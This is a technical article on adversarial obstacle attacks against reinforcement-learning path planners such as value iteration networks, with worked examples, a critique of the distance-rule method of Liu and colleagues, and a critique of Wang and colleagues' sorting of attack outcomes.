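# Adversarial Obstacle Placement for Testing Reinforcement-Learning Navigation Planners

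## Grid maps, learned planners and obstacle attacks

Adversarial obstacle placement is a method for testing navigation systems. The tester takes a map on which a system reaches its goal, uses an algorithm to choose a few more cells to block, and runs the system again. The systems tested are learned planners, which are trained to navigate instead of computing each route with a search algorithm. Most of them learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards. Such planners can do well on many maps and still fail to reach the goal when a short wall is added, even when a free path remains that a standard search algorithm would find immediately.

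Chen, Niu and colleagues (2018) described an early obstacle attack in *Gradient Band-based Adversarial Training for Generalized Attack Immunity of A3C Path Finding*. They trained an agent to cross a grid map, a rectangle of free and blocked cells with a start and a goal. The agent crossed smoothly until they added a baffle, a short straight wall. On some of the altered maps it wandered and never reached the goal, and on others it took ten or even hundreds of times as long as before. An agent using Q-learning, an older and simpler method, went around the wall and reached the goal, so the wall had not blocked every route.

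The failure may simply be a defect in the trained agent. But the agent had trained on the map without the wall and received information only about its immediate surroundings, and the wall may also have lengthened the best route. Each of these points affects how to interpret the failure, and weighing them requires some technical tools.

### The map as a decision problem

Researchers usually describe a grid map as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. It has states $s$ (here the free cells), actions $a$ (the moves), a reward $R(s,a)$ for each move, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance of landing in cell $s'$ after move $a$ in cell $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current cell and move. On most grid maps chance plays no part, and a move to the right ends one cell to the right. In *Value Iteration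 Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) used fairly standard rewards for their reinforcement-learning experiments: +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other move. The small penalty gives short routes a higher total reward than long ones, as does the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each move of delay.

A policy is a rule that assigns a move, or a set of probabilities over moves, to each cell. The state value $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward to be had on average from cell $s$ onward, and the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the same total when the first move is $a$. Under the best possible policy the two satisfy

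$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a).$$

Given the map and the rewards, a computer can solve these equations by value iteration. It starts with zero everywhere, applies the equations to every cell, and repeats until the values stop changing. The values form a landscape that rises towards the goal and bends around obstacles, and a planner that always makes the move with the highest Q-value climbs it. Several of the attacks on learned planners search for weak places in that landscape.

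Q-learning does without the transition probabilities. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning*, a survey, trace it to a 1989 dissertation by Watkins. The agent moves about, and after each move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ it corrects a single entry in a table:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

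The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one at each step.

The agent runs several times from A to the goal along a corridor of three cells: A, B and the goal. The rewards are those given above, $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha=0.5$, and every table entry starts at zero.

| After run | Q(A, right) | Q(B, right) |
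|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.005 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2175 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.875 |
| many | 0.89 | 1 |

On the first run, the entries for B are still zero, so the estimate for the move out of A is just the penalty, −0.01, and half of that goes into the table. The next move reaches the goal, which raises that move's entry to 0.5. On the second run, the new estimate for A is −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.44, and the entry moves halfway towards it. Repeated runs spread the goal's reward back to earlier cells, one cell at a time.

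Suppose someone now blocks B and opens a way round it. If learning has stopped, the table doesn't change, so right still has the highest Q-value in A, and an agent that always picks the highest-valued move will push against the wall for ever. If learning continues, each failed push lowers that value. The first lowers it from 0.89 to about 0.84, because the agent receives the penalty and is still in A. Before long, another move has the highest value.

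Q-learning normally trains on the map it has to navigate. If the Q-learning agent in the baffle example trained with the wall in place, it had an advantage over an agent trained before the wall existed. Its success would then prove that a path was open, but would be much weaker evidence of which method is better.

### DQN, A3C and VIN

A table needs an entry for every state, which is impractical when the state is a camera image or a full layout of obstacles. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network called a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes in the state (in that paper, four recent frames of a video game) and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The program usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes chooses one at random to keep exploring. The share of random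 moves fell from all of them at the start of training to one in ten after a million frames.

Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate $Q(s,a;\theta)$ from a network with weights $\theta$ and the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta_{\text{old}})$, computed with slightly older weights. This is another form of the Q-learning update. The program stores past moves in a replay memory and learns from random samples of them, because consecutive moves are too similar to be good training data.

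A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic, learns a policy directly. In the version that Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, one network produces both a probability for each move and an estimate of the state value. Several copies of the agent run in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and all of them update the same weights. After a stretch of $k$ moves that leads from cell $s_0$ to cell $s_k$ and earns the rewards $r_1$ to $r_k$, the algorithm computes the advantage

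$$A=\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_k+\gamma^k V(s_k)\right]-V(s_0),$$

which measures how much better things went than the value estimate had predicted. A positive advantage raises the probability of the moves just made, and a negative one lowers it. In the corridor, with current estimates of 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, a single step to the right has an advantage of −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.21, so stepping right in A becomes more likely.

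The effect of an added wall on a trained A3C agent depends on how the agent picks its moves. An agent that has no memory and always makes the most probable move is trapped once it returns to a cell it has already visited, because it will make the same move there as before. An agent that samples its moves from the probabilities will eventually leave the loop. This may be why the same kind of wall can cause an endless loop in one run and a very long delay in another.

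VIN, the value iteration network of Tamar and colleagues, builds the planning computation into the network itself. They noticed that one round of value iteration on a grid looks like one layer of an image-processing network: every cell combines the rewards and values of its neighbours, then keeps the maximum over moves. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) gives the layer in a compact form,

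$$Q_{a,s}^{(k)}=\sum_{\delta}\left(P^R_{a,\delta}\,\hat R_{s+\delta}+P^V_{a,\delta}\,V^{(k-1)}_{s+\delta}\right),\qquad V_s^{(k)}=\max_a Q_{a,s}^{(k)},$$

where $\delta$ runs over a cell and its neighbours, $\hat R$ is a map of rewards that the network infers from the picture of the obstacles, and the filters $P^R$ and $P^V$ are learned. The network repeats the layer $K$ times, reads off the Q-values at the current cell, and turns them into probabilities over moves.

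The planning module applies the same filters in every cell, so it models every move as possible everywhere and can represent a wall only as a patch of very low reward. Tamar and colleagues found that, after training, rewards were strongly negative at obstacles and values sloped around them towards the goal. But the slope is an approximation, and in the experiments in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, a VIN often got stuck at local minima of its value function and stopped moving.

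The number of rounds, $K$, also limits the planner. If the goal is $L$ moves away, the network needs at least $L$ rounds before any information about it reaches the current cell. Tamar and colleagues used 36 rounds on maps of 28 by 28 cells, which is plenty when obstacles are scattered. If a wall lengthened the best route to 40 moves, the planning module would carry no information about the goal to the starting cell, however well it had been trained.

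### What the planner receives, and how many maps it trained on

The name of an agent's algorithm is a poor guide to how an added wall will affect the agent. Mnih and colleagues tested their A3C agent on a game called Labyrinth, where it received colour images of 84 by 84 pixels from inside a maze. Each episode used a new random maze, so the agent had to learn a general way of exploring to score well. Chen and colleagues' A3C agent received only whether there was an obstacle at its position, which directions were open, and whether it had arrived. They trained one agent for each clean map, which did not require it to learn a general way of getting round walls, and then ran it on altered versions of the same map.

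DQN has a similar history. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that the Atari method used one architecture and one training procedure for every game, but a network trained for one game could not play another well. A second map may be as unfamiliar to a network trained on a single map as a second game would be. *Adversarial Examples Construction Towards White-Box Q Table Variation in DQN Pathfinding Training* (Bai, Niu and colleagues, 2018) instead studied a DQN that was still learning. According to the 2019 survey, with enough training the DQN still settled on a path despite the added points, but less efficiently. Such an attack slows learning rather than breaking a trained planner.

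By contrast, the VIN of Tamar and colleagues takes the whole map as input, with one image of the obstacles and one of the goal, so a new wall appears in its input before the first move. It was trained on 5,000 random maps, with seven shortest paths on each, and tested on new ones. It reached the goal without touching an obstacle in 99.6% of cases at 8 by 8 cells and 97% at 28 by 28, compared with 97.9% and 74.2% for an ordinary image-processing network. When such a planner fails on a map with one extra wall, the failure is harder to excuse because the planner was trained to cope with unfamiliar obstacles. However, long straight walls may be rare among randomly scattered obstacles, and the planner fails on about 3% of 28-by-28 maps even without an attacker.

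Calling the VIN a reinforcement-learning planner is also slightly imprecise. Those figures come from a network trained to imitate an optimal planner. Tamar and colleagues trained another version by reinforcement learning, and it reached the goal on 90.9% of new 8 by 8 maps and 82.5% of new 16 by 16 maps. Papers on attacks class both versions as reinforcement learning.

### Real walls, noisy pixels and ghost walls

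An obstacle attack adds or moves real obstacles in the environment so that the target planner (the trained system under test) fails, loses time or changes its path. The attacked map is the original map with the attacker's obstacles in it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *A Training-based Identification Approach to VIN Adversarial Examples*, use "adversarial example" in this sense. Elsewhere in machine learning, the term usually means an input with a disturbance too faint for people to notice. Most early attacks on reinforcement learning were of that kind. For example, a little noise on the screen of a video game makes the trained program move its paddle the wrong way. Chen and colleagues call examples with such faint disturbances "implicit" and those with visible walls "dominant". They argue that pixel noise cannot affect their A3C agent because it never receives an image.

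False sensor data can resemble an obstacle attack. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, studied four agents on 8-by-8 grids, each with a small window onto its surroundings. The attacker slightly altered the numbers in that window at every step, so that walls seemed to appear where there were none and real ones faded, although the grid itself never changed. Success fell from 95.8% to 2.5% under the strongest attack.

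If an attack leaves the real map unchanged, the right move in each cell stays the same, so any change of move the attack causes is an error. Adding a real wall can change the right move, so a planner that takes a different path on the attacked map may be correct.

Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by the component they disturb: the state, the action, the model or the reward. A real obstacle disturbs more than one of these components. It changes the transitions of the Markov decision process, because a move that used to succeed now fails, and it changes what the planner observes nearby.

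### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker reads the planner's internal values or parameters, such as the Q-values of every cell or the slope of the state values. A black-box attacker has no such access but can usually run the planner and watch what it does. The 2019 survey by Chen and colleagues defines the terms similarly and mentions a variant where the attacker can also use the training simulator.

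Black-box and white-box attacks are harder to distinguish in path planning, because a black-box attacker often knows the full map, the start and goal, and the path the planner took. In *Adversarial Plannning* (2022), which targets search programs, the black-box attacker knows even more. It lacks only the program's rule for estimating the remaining distance, and substitutes a different one. By contrast, *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) describes an attack on robot arms that never queries the planner.

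Attackers also differ in what they count as success:

- Non-arrival. The planner never reaches the goal, whether it stops, loops or hits an obstacle.
- Delay. The planner arrives late. Chen and colleagues accept an attack as successful if the agent misses the goal or exceeds a time threshold, and weight the first more heavily.
- A changed path, even one that is no longer than before.
- A high planner excess, meaning a path much longer than the best one on the attacked map.
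- Few obstacles. This normally comes in as a budget alongside one of the other aims, since anyone can stop a robot with enough bricks.

Delay is weak evidence of a fault, because obstacles also delay planners that work perfectly. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports delays for A\*, a classical algorithm that finds shortest paths without learning. The length of the delay depended heavily on the layout, the alternative routes and when the obstacle appeared. A changed path is even weaker evidence, because any competent planner will change its path when an obstacle blocks the old one.

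Non-arrival indicates a planner failure only if the map is solvable, meaning that at least one free path joins start and goal. The arm attack in *Occluding the Solution Space* tries to remove every valid path by placing up to a fixed number of obstacles. That is a sensible goal for a saboteur, but it has no value as a test of a particular planner because every planner fails when no path exists.

### Separating the map from the planner

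Even on a solvable map, an added wall can both lengthen the best route and mislead the planner. Here is an open 7-by-7 map before and after an attack that adds a three-cell baffle. The planner can move up, down, left and right.

```
 original map         attacked map
 . . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
 . . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
 . . . . . . .        . . . # . . .
 S . . . . . G        S . . # . . G
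 . . . . . . .        . . . # . . .
 . . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
 . . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
```

Suppose the planner finds the shortest path from S to G on the original map, which takes 6 moves. On the attacked map, the shortest path has to go up two rows and come down again, so it takes 10 moves. The shortest-path increase is the difference, 4 moves, which no planner could avoid. Now suppose the planner walks up to the wall, steps down a row and back again three times, and then goes over the top. Its path takes 16 moves. The planner excess is the length of the planner's path minus the length of the shortest path on the same map, here 16 − 10 = 6 moves.

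The planner's path is 10 moves longer with the three cells blocked. The change to the map accounts for 4 of those moves and the planner for the other 6, but comparing only the planner's two paths would not reveal this split.

The same split applies to rewards. With +1 at the goal, −0.01 for every other move and $\gamma=0.9$, a 6-move path from S has a return of about 0.55, a 10-move path 0.33, and a 16-move path 0.13. The wall alone lowers a perfect planner's return by 0.22. The remaining loss of 0.20 is the planner's regret, which some methods use to train an attacker.

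Small changes to the set-up greatly alter these numbers. If the start is in the bottom left corner and the goal in the top right, the same wall adds no moves to the best route, because many 12-move routes avoid it. *Adversarial Plannning* notes the same difficulty for an attacker: one wall may not lengthen the route when separate, equally short paths exist. If the start and goal stay in their original positions but diagonal moves are allowed, as in the main experiments by Tamar and colleagues, the best route goes around the top of the wall in 6 moves, the same number as without the wall. Any extra moves the planner makes are then its own error.

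Breadth-first search gives both measures almost instantly on a grid like this. It spreads out from the start one move at a time, so the first path it finds to the goal is the shortest, and if it never reaches the goal, the map is unsolvable.

Planner excess cannot be measured, however, when the planner never reaches the goal, because there is no path length to compare. Tamar and colleagues reported a success rate together with the average difference from the shortest path among successful runs, which was 0.086 on 28 by 28 grids. Under attack, this average can improve while the planner gets worse, because the runs with the longest detours drop out of it when they become failures.

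### The first attacks

Obstacle attacks on learned path planners began in 2017 and 2018, largely in one group at Beijing Jiaotong University. The 2019 survey lists four attacks, by Liu and colleagues against VIN, Xiang and colleagues against Q-learning, Bai and colleagues against DQN, and Chen and colleagues against A3C. The author lists overlap, and the survey comes from the same laboratory, so the group is partly assessing its own work. The survey criticizes the first three attacks for being tested only on maps of 28 by 28 cells or smaller, whereas the A3C experiments used maps of up to 100 by 100. Liu and colleagues' attack came first and targeted VIN, the planner with the best record on maps outside its training set.

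## Placing obstacles by distance rules against value iteration networks

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *A Method to Effectively Detect Vulnerabilities on Path Planning of VIN*, looked for free cells where an added obstacle would change a VIN's path. An attacker could find these cells by blocking each free cell in turn and rerunning the planner, but a 28-by-28 map has several hundred of them. They therefore wanted a score that an attacker could calculate for every cell after running the planner only once.

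They expected such cells to exist because a VIN repeatedly updates its values over the whole map, so an error in one place can spread and grow. An extra obstacle that looks ordinary to a person might send the planner the wrong way.

The attacker has the whole map, including the obstacles, the start and the goal, and knows that the planner is a VIN and which path it takes. Liu and colleagues also give the attacker the theoretical shortest path, but their distance formulas use neither that path nor the network's weights or Q-values. Chen and colleagues class the attack as black-box in their 2019 survey. Anyone could compute the same scores for a path from A\* or one drawn by hand. Anything specific to the VIN is in the rules behind the score, which came from trial runs against it.

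### The three rules and the score

The trial runs suggested three regularities:

- The farther an obstacle is from the VIN's path, the less it disturbs the path.
- Obstacles around a turning point, where the path changes direction, succeed most often.
- An obstacle close to the goal is less likely to change the path.

Let $X=\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}$ be the cells of the VIN's path, with the goal $x_n$ last, and let $T$ be the set of turning points. The subscripts $r$ and $c$ stand for a cell's row and column. For a free cell $y$ off the path, the rules use three distances:

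$$d_1(y)=\min_{x\in X}\sqrt{(x_r-y_r)^2+(x_c-y_c)^2}$$

$$d_2(y)=\min_{t\in T}\max\left(|t_r-y_r|,\,|t_c-y_c|\right)$$

$$d_3(y)=\max\left(|x_{n,r}-y_r|,\,|x_{n,c}-y_c|\right)$$

The distance to the path, $d_1$, is Euclidean (straight-line). The distance to the nearest turning point, $d_2$, and the distance to the goal are Chebyshev distances, which count the steps needed on an empty grid when a diagonal step counts as one. This suits a planner that can move diagonally. The attacker finds turning points by comparing the direction of each step with that of the next. A straight path has no turning points, so $d_2$ is undefined for it.

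The score is a weighted sum of the distances:

$$v(y)=\omega_1 d_1(y)+\omega_2 d_2(y)+\omega_3 d_3(y).$$

With fixed weights this would rank the cells backwards, because a cell far from the path and its turns would outscore one right beside them. Liu and colleagues therefore make $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ decay exponentially, so that each product rises over a short range and then falls. The parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ control where each product peaks and how fast it drops. The simplest such weight, $e^{-d/\theta}$, gives the product $d\,e^{-d/\theta}$, which is zero at $d=0$ and peaks at $d=\theta$ with a height of $\theta/e$. The goal rule doesn't need this decay, because a greater distance from the goal should raise the score. Liu and colleagues consider this rule the least important of the three and keep $\omega_3$ constant.

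Existing obstacles and cells on the path score zero. The attacker blocks the highest-scoring remaining cells until it reaches its budget.

### Scoring three cells by hand

On this open map the planner goes from S to G in six moves. Stars mark its path, T is the only turning point, and a, b and c are candidate cells.

```
 . . . . . . .
 . . c . . . b
 . . . . . . G
 . . . . . * .
 . . a . * . .
 S * * T . . .
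 . . . . . . .
```

The table uses the simple weight above with $\theta_1=\theta_2=1$ and $\omega_3=0.01$, values chosen only for illustration.

| Cell | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $d_3$ | Path term | Turn term | Goal term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.04 | 0.776 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.073 | 0.01 | 0.451 |
| c | 3.61 | 4 | 4 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.04 | 0.211 |

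Cell a ties for the highest score on the map. Cell b is just as close to the path but far from the turn, and c is far from both. The five highest-scoring cells all touch T, so an attacker with several obstacles would cluster them around that corner.

The ranking depends heavily on the parameters. If $\omega_3$ rises above 0.09, c overtakes b, although c is far from the path. On a 28-by-28 map the distance to the goal can reach 27, so a weight of 0.1 could add 2.7 to a score, while the path and turn terms together never exceed 0.74. The ranking would then depend almost entirely on the "least important" rule. If $\theta_1$ is 2 instead of 1, a cell two steps from the path gets a higher path term than a cell right next to it, which contradicts the rule the term is meant to express.

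### The old path stays open

Because cells on the path score zero, the attacker never blocks the path. Liu and colleagues don't discuss what follows from this, but it makes their attack an unusually clean test. The attacked map is always solvable, because the planner has already reached the goal by a path that is still free. The best route on the attacked map also can't be longer than that path. If that path was a shortest one on the original map, the shortest-path increase is zero. Otherwise the increase is at most the planner excess on the original map, which was close to zero on average for the VIN of Tamar and colleagues.

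If a planner has exact values, follows a shortest path, and breaks ties between moves by a fixed order of preference, blocking a cell off that path will not change its route. The block leaves the Q-value of every move along the path unchanged and can only lower the Q-values of other moves. In each cell on the path, the old move is therefore still one of the best, and no move that the planner prefers in a tie has become equal to it. So if a VIN that was on a shortest path changes course after such a block, its values must be inexact. The change may still be harmless, because the open map above has 50 different six-move paths from S to G, and switching between them does not make the route longer.

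The guarantee can fail where the path runs diagonally. If the planner may not pass between two blocked cells that touch at a corner, an attacker can close the path by blocking the cells on either side of a diagonal step. Two of the five best cells in the example form such a pair. The rule against blocking path cells also may not always have held in practice. Wang and colleagues, from the same group, generated maps with this method and described the milder results as the planner going around the added obstacle, which it would not need to do if the obstacle were off its path.

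An obstacle beside the path most likely misleads a VIN through the reward map that the network infers from the picture of the obstacles. *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* (2021) compared this map with a simpler, sparse one and found the VIN's version messy and sensitive to the layout. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) points out a related limit, which is that the VIN penalizes a cell whichever way the planner enters it and cannot penalize one particular step between two cells. If a new obstacle also lowers the inferred rewards of the free cells around it, the old path becomes less attractive even though no obstacle is on it.

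This might also explain the rule about turning points. Where a path turns, the planner switches from one move to another, so the two moves may have nearly equal Q-values and a small error could reverse their order. Liu and colleagues did not look at the Q-values, so this is a guess.

### The experiment

Liu and colleagues generated 20,000 maps of 28 by 28 cells with random starts and goals. They trained a VIN on 10,000 of them, using its inventors' published code. They then ran the VIN on the other 10,000, discarded the maps on which it failed to reach the goal, and used 5,000 of the rest as the test set. This filtering was sensible because it ensured that the VIN had solved every test map before the attack.

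On one illustrative map, they blocked each of the five top-scoring cells in turn, and four of these obstacles changed the VIN's path. They also showed maps with obstacles added at two of the top five cells, chosen at random, but they picked these maps because the attack had worked well on them.

Liu and colleagues compared score-based placement with random placement on the full test set. Both methods succeeded more often with more obstacles. Score-based placement was well ahead even with few obstacles, and its success rate rose more as the number grew. Liu and colleagues nevertheless concede that their success rates were not very high. For a sense of scale, when one obstacle was added to each of Wang and colleagues' later maps, the VIN's path stayed exactly the same on 2,088 of 5,000 (42%).

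The criterion for success was also loose. According to Wang and colleagues, the earlier team checked by eye for differences between the two paths on each pair of maps. That counts a switch between two equally short paths as a success, along with a failure to arrive. The experiment therefore shows that blocking cells beside the path often changes a VIN's route, but provides much less evidence of how often it harms navigation.

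Even failures to reach the goal need a baseline, because a VIN fails on a few new maps without any attacker. A map with one more scattered obstacle still looks much like the training maps, so some of the failures might also occur on new maps drawn at random.

### How well the results support the rules

In their survey, Chen and colleagues object that the rules come from a summary of successful attacks and not from an analysis of the VIN's algorithm. Looking only at successes can mislead. If someone tries 100 cells near turning points and 10 elsewhere, and succeeds with 40 of the first group and 5 of the second, eight in nine successes lie near a turning point, even though cells elsewhere worked more often (50% against 40%). The 5,000 test maps partly answer this objection, because the score was not built around them. But Liu and colleagues tested only the complete score, so their results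 don't show how much each rule contributes, and the turning-point rule alone might do as well as all three.

The random comparison makes this hard to settle because Liu and colleagues drew its cells at random from selected areas, such as the surroundings of turning points, rather than from the whole map. The baseline therefore already included part of their own method. This probably makes the score's lead look smaller than it would against truly random placement, where many obstacles would land far from the path and have no effect. The comparison also doesn't show how often one obstacle placed anywhere on the map changes a VIN's path.

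Liu and colleagues attribute the modest success rates to the variety of the test maps, some of which place the start and goal so close together that hardly any obstacle could interfere. Such maps do exist, but they are too rare to explain much. If the start and goal are random cells in an empty 28-by-28 grid, they are within three moves of each other about 5% of the time and within five moves about 12% of the time. Adding obstacles and removing unsolved maps would shift these figures somewhat, but would still leave them well below the 42% of maps on which one obstacle changed nothing in Wang and colleagues' tests. On most of those maps, the VIN had a fair distance to cover and coped with the obstacle.

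### Later versions of the VIN

Liu and colleagues thought that their method would probably work on other reinforcement-learning planners too. The VIN has had many successors, but their designers mostly wanted them to handle longer routes and larger maps. *Value Iteration Networks on Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2019) describes a planner that uses several maps at different levels of detail at once, and reports that ordinary VINs become unstable on large maps. It counts a run as successful only if the planner reaches the goal without a collision and in at most twice the optimal number of moves. That criterion would suit an obstacle attack because the tester can recompute the optimal number after adding the obstacles.

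The planner in *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* bears more directly on the weakness that Liu and colleagues may have exploited. It replaces the inferred reward map with a sparse one, and its values change sharply at the edges of obstacles, much as they do in exact value iteration. If an obstacle beside the path does harm because the rewards are blurred, this planner should be harder to attack.

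The very deep versions of 2024 changed the VIN more radically. *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (2024) added shortcuts between layers so that networks with hundreds of layers could learn, and reached the goal in 90% of cases on 25-by-25 mazes when the shortest path was 200 moves long. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, went further with the Dynamic Transition VIN, or DT-VIN. Each of its layers computes

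$$V^{(n)}_{i,j}=\max_a\sum_{i',j'}T_{i,j,a,i',j'}\left(R_{i-i',j-j'}+V^{(n-1)}_{i-i',j-j'}\right),$$

where the filter $T$, unlike the original VIN's, carries the cell's own coordinates $i,j$. A small network reads the patch of map around each cell and produces a filter for that cell, so the planner can treat a move into a wall as closed instead of merely unrewarding. To make 5,000 layers trainable, Wang, Wu and colleagues also compare the outputs of many intermediate layers with the correct move, but only those layers deep enough for news of the goal to have reached the start.

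They trained on 25,000 mazes and tested on 5,000 new ones. On 35-by-35 mazes, the networks reached the goal in these percentages of cases:

| Network | Shortest path 1–100 moves | 100–200 | 200–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 68.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Highway VIN | 90.7 | 65.5 | 54.4 |
| DT-VIN | 100 | 99.99 | 99.8 |

On 100-by-100 mazes whose shortest path was 1,200 to 1,800 moves long, the DT-VIN still succeeded in about 89% of cases, while every other network had a success rate of zero. Putting the old fixed filters back sharply reduced the DT-VIN's success rate, even with all the extra layers.

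A deeper network helps when a long wall forces a detour that takes more moves than a shallow network has rounds. Depth should do little against obstacles placed by the distance rules, which leave the old path open. The filters that depend on the map are more promising against these obstacles, because the network no longer has to represent every wall through the reward map alone.

No published work seems to repeat the attack on these later networks. Their success rates on new mazes don't show that they would resist it, because the original VIN also did well on new maps, and a single well-placed obstacle could still change its path. Mazes are also a poor substitute for maps with scattered obstacles, since a maze often has only one sensible route, which leaves fewer chances to draw the planner away from it. A direct test would block cells beside a DT-VIN's path on maps it already solves, and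 count how often it then fails to arrive or takes a longer route than before.

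## Sorting successful from failed attacks on value iteration networks

Counting how often an obstacle changes a planner's path requires comparing the paths before and after the attack. The paper that proposed the distance rules did this by eye, which takes more than four hours for 5,000 pairs at about three seconds each. Wang and colleagues wrote a program to do it instead, so they had to define a successful attack. The success rate across their 5,000 runs is 33%, 37% or 58%, depending on the definition.

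### Four outcomes

Wang and colleagues took 5,000 maps of 28 by 28 cells with random obstacles, starts and goals, and used the distance rules to add one obstacle to each. They ran a VIN on both versions of every map and sorted the pairs of paths into four classes:

- Unreached: the path on the attacked map does not get to the goal.
- Fork: the planner arrives by a very different route.
- Detour: the planner arrives by a slightly different route, keeping the same general direction.
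- Unchanged: the two paths are identical.

A threshold of four cells separates forks from detours. Let $(x,y)$ be a cell of the original path and $(x',y')$ a cell of the attacked path, both taken from the parts where the paths differ. The largest vertical and horizontal gaps between the paths are

$$g_v=\max_{x=x'}|y-y'|,\qquad g_h=\max_{y=y'}|x-x'|.$$

The pair is a fork if both gaps are greater than four and a detour if neither is. Wang and colleagues note that the threshold depends on map size but give no rule for adjusting it.

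They count an attack as successful if it significantly changes the path, which in their view covers unreached paths and forks.

| Outcome | Pairs | Share | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreached | 1,632 | 32.6% | success |
| Fork | 204 | 4.1% | success |
| Detour | 1,076 | 21.5% | failure |
| Unchanged | 2,088 | 41.8% | failure |

By this definition, 1,836 attacks succeeded, or 36.7%. The figure would be 58.2% if any difference between the paths counted, as it did for the earlier team, and 32.6% if only missing the goal counted. The choice of definition affects the result far more than sampling error, which is about 1.3 percentage points either way on 5,000 maps.

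Wang and colleagues write in their discussion that most pairs were unreached paths on which the attack failed. But in their table, unchanged paths are the largest class, and unreached paths count as successes. They probably confused their abbreviations UrP (unreached paths) and UcP (unchanged paths).

The 32.6% is the most informative figure because, on maps of the same size without an attacker, the VIN of Tamar and colleagues missed the goal or hit an obstacle only 3% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the two figures come from separately trained networks and Wang and colleagues did not test randomly placed obstacles. Still, a tenfold difference is hard to explain by ordinary variation between networks.

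### Two checks and a classifier

The program first compares the last cells of the two paths. If they differ, it labels the pair unreached. It then compares the paths cell by cell, and if they are identical, it labels the pair unchanged. These two checks determine the labels for 3,720 of the 5,000 pairs.

For the other 1,280, the program draws both paths on a blank map, the original in red and the attacked path in blue, with red on top where they overlap. It leaves out the obstacles so that they don't affect the result. An image classifier then labels the picture as a fork or a detour.

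Wang and colleagues compared three classifiers. A support vector machine (SVM) is an older method that looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a common choice for images, and a multilayer perceptron is a plainer neural network. The researchers trained the classifiers on 70% of the pictures and tested them on the other 30%. Because forks were scarce, they flipped and rotated the fork pictures until the training set had as many forks as detours.

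| Classifier | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.97 | 46 s |
| CNN | 0.76 | 474 s |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.68 | 105 s |

With the SVM, the program sorted 100 pairs in 0.22 seconds, while sorting by eye took about 300 seconds. Only 40 of the pairs were forks or detours and needed the classifier. The timing covers only the sorting of finished paths, not the VIN's runs, which Wang and colleagues describe as slow.

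Wang and colleagues say they tested both neural networks on the real mix of forks and detours, and 84% of the pictures in that mix are detours. A program that always answered "detour" would therefore be more accurate than either network. But that program would never find a fork, so accuracy is a poor measure of usefulness here, and the networks may still be more useful than their scores suggest.

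The SVM's accuracy of 0.97 does beat 84%. It made about 12 errors on 384 test pictures, of which about 61 would be forks. If every error were on a fork, the SVM would miss one fork in five. This is unlikely, because Wang and colleagues also report a nearly perfect precision-recall curve, which measures how well a classifier finds the rarer class. However, they describe making the rotated copies before splitting the pictures into training and test sets. If they worked in that order, the SVM may have trained on rotated versions of its test pictures. Without the extra copies, its accuracy was 0.91.

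None of this has much effect on the success rate. If the SVM mislabelled 3% of the 1,280 pictures, those 38 maps could change the success rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. The comparison of last cells accounts for 89% of the successes.

I'm also not convinced that the task needed a classifier.

A computer can compare all 900 pairs of cells from two 30-cell paths and find both gaps in a fraction of a second. Wang and colleagues argue that comparing coordinates would take too long for these two classes, but someone first had to label 1,280 pictures, which takes about an hour at three seconds each. They don't explain how they chose the labels. If they applied the four-cell threshold, the same calculation could have sorted the maps without a classifier. If they judged by eye, the 0.97 measures agreement with a person's judgement rather than with the threshold.

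The abstract of the journal version, *A Training-Based Identification Approach to VIN Adversarial Examples in Path Planning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2021), describes the same combination of path comparison and image classification and gives no new figures.

### What counts as missing the goal

The comparison of last cells produces most of the successes, so its details matter more than the classifier's. The program compares the end of the attacked path with the end of the original path, not with the goal. This makes no difference if the VIN reached the goal on the original map. The earlier team reported removing the maps on which the VIN failed, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing so.

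If the two paths end in different cells, the program labels the pair unreached and counts the attack as successful. It does this even when the VIN gets stuck on the original map and the added obstacle steers it to the goal. It also counts a success when the VIN gets stuck on both maps but in different cells. If the VIN gets stuck in the same cell both times, the program treats the pair as if both paths had reached the goal.

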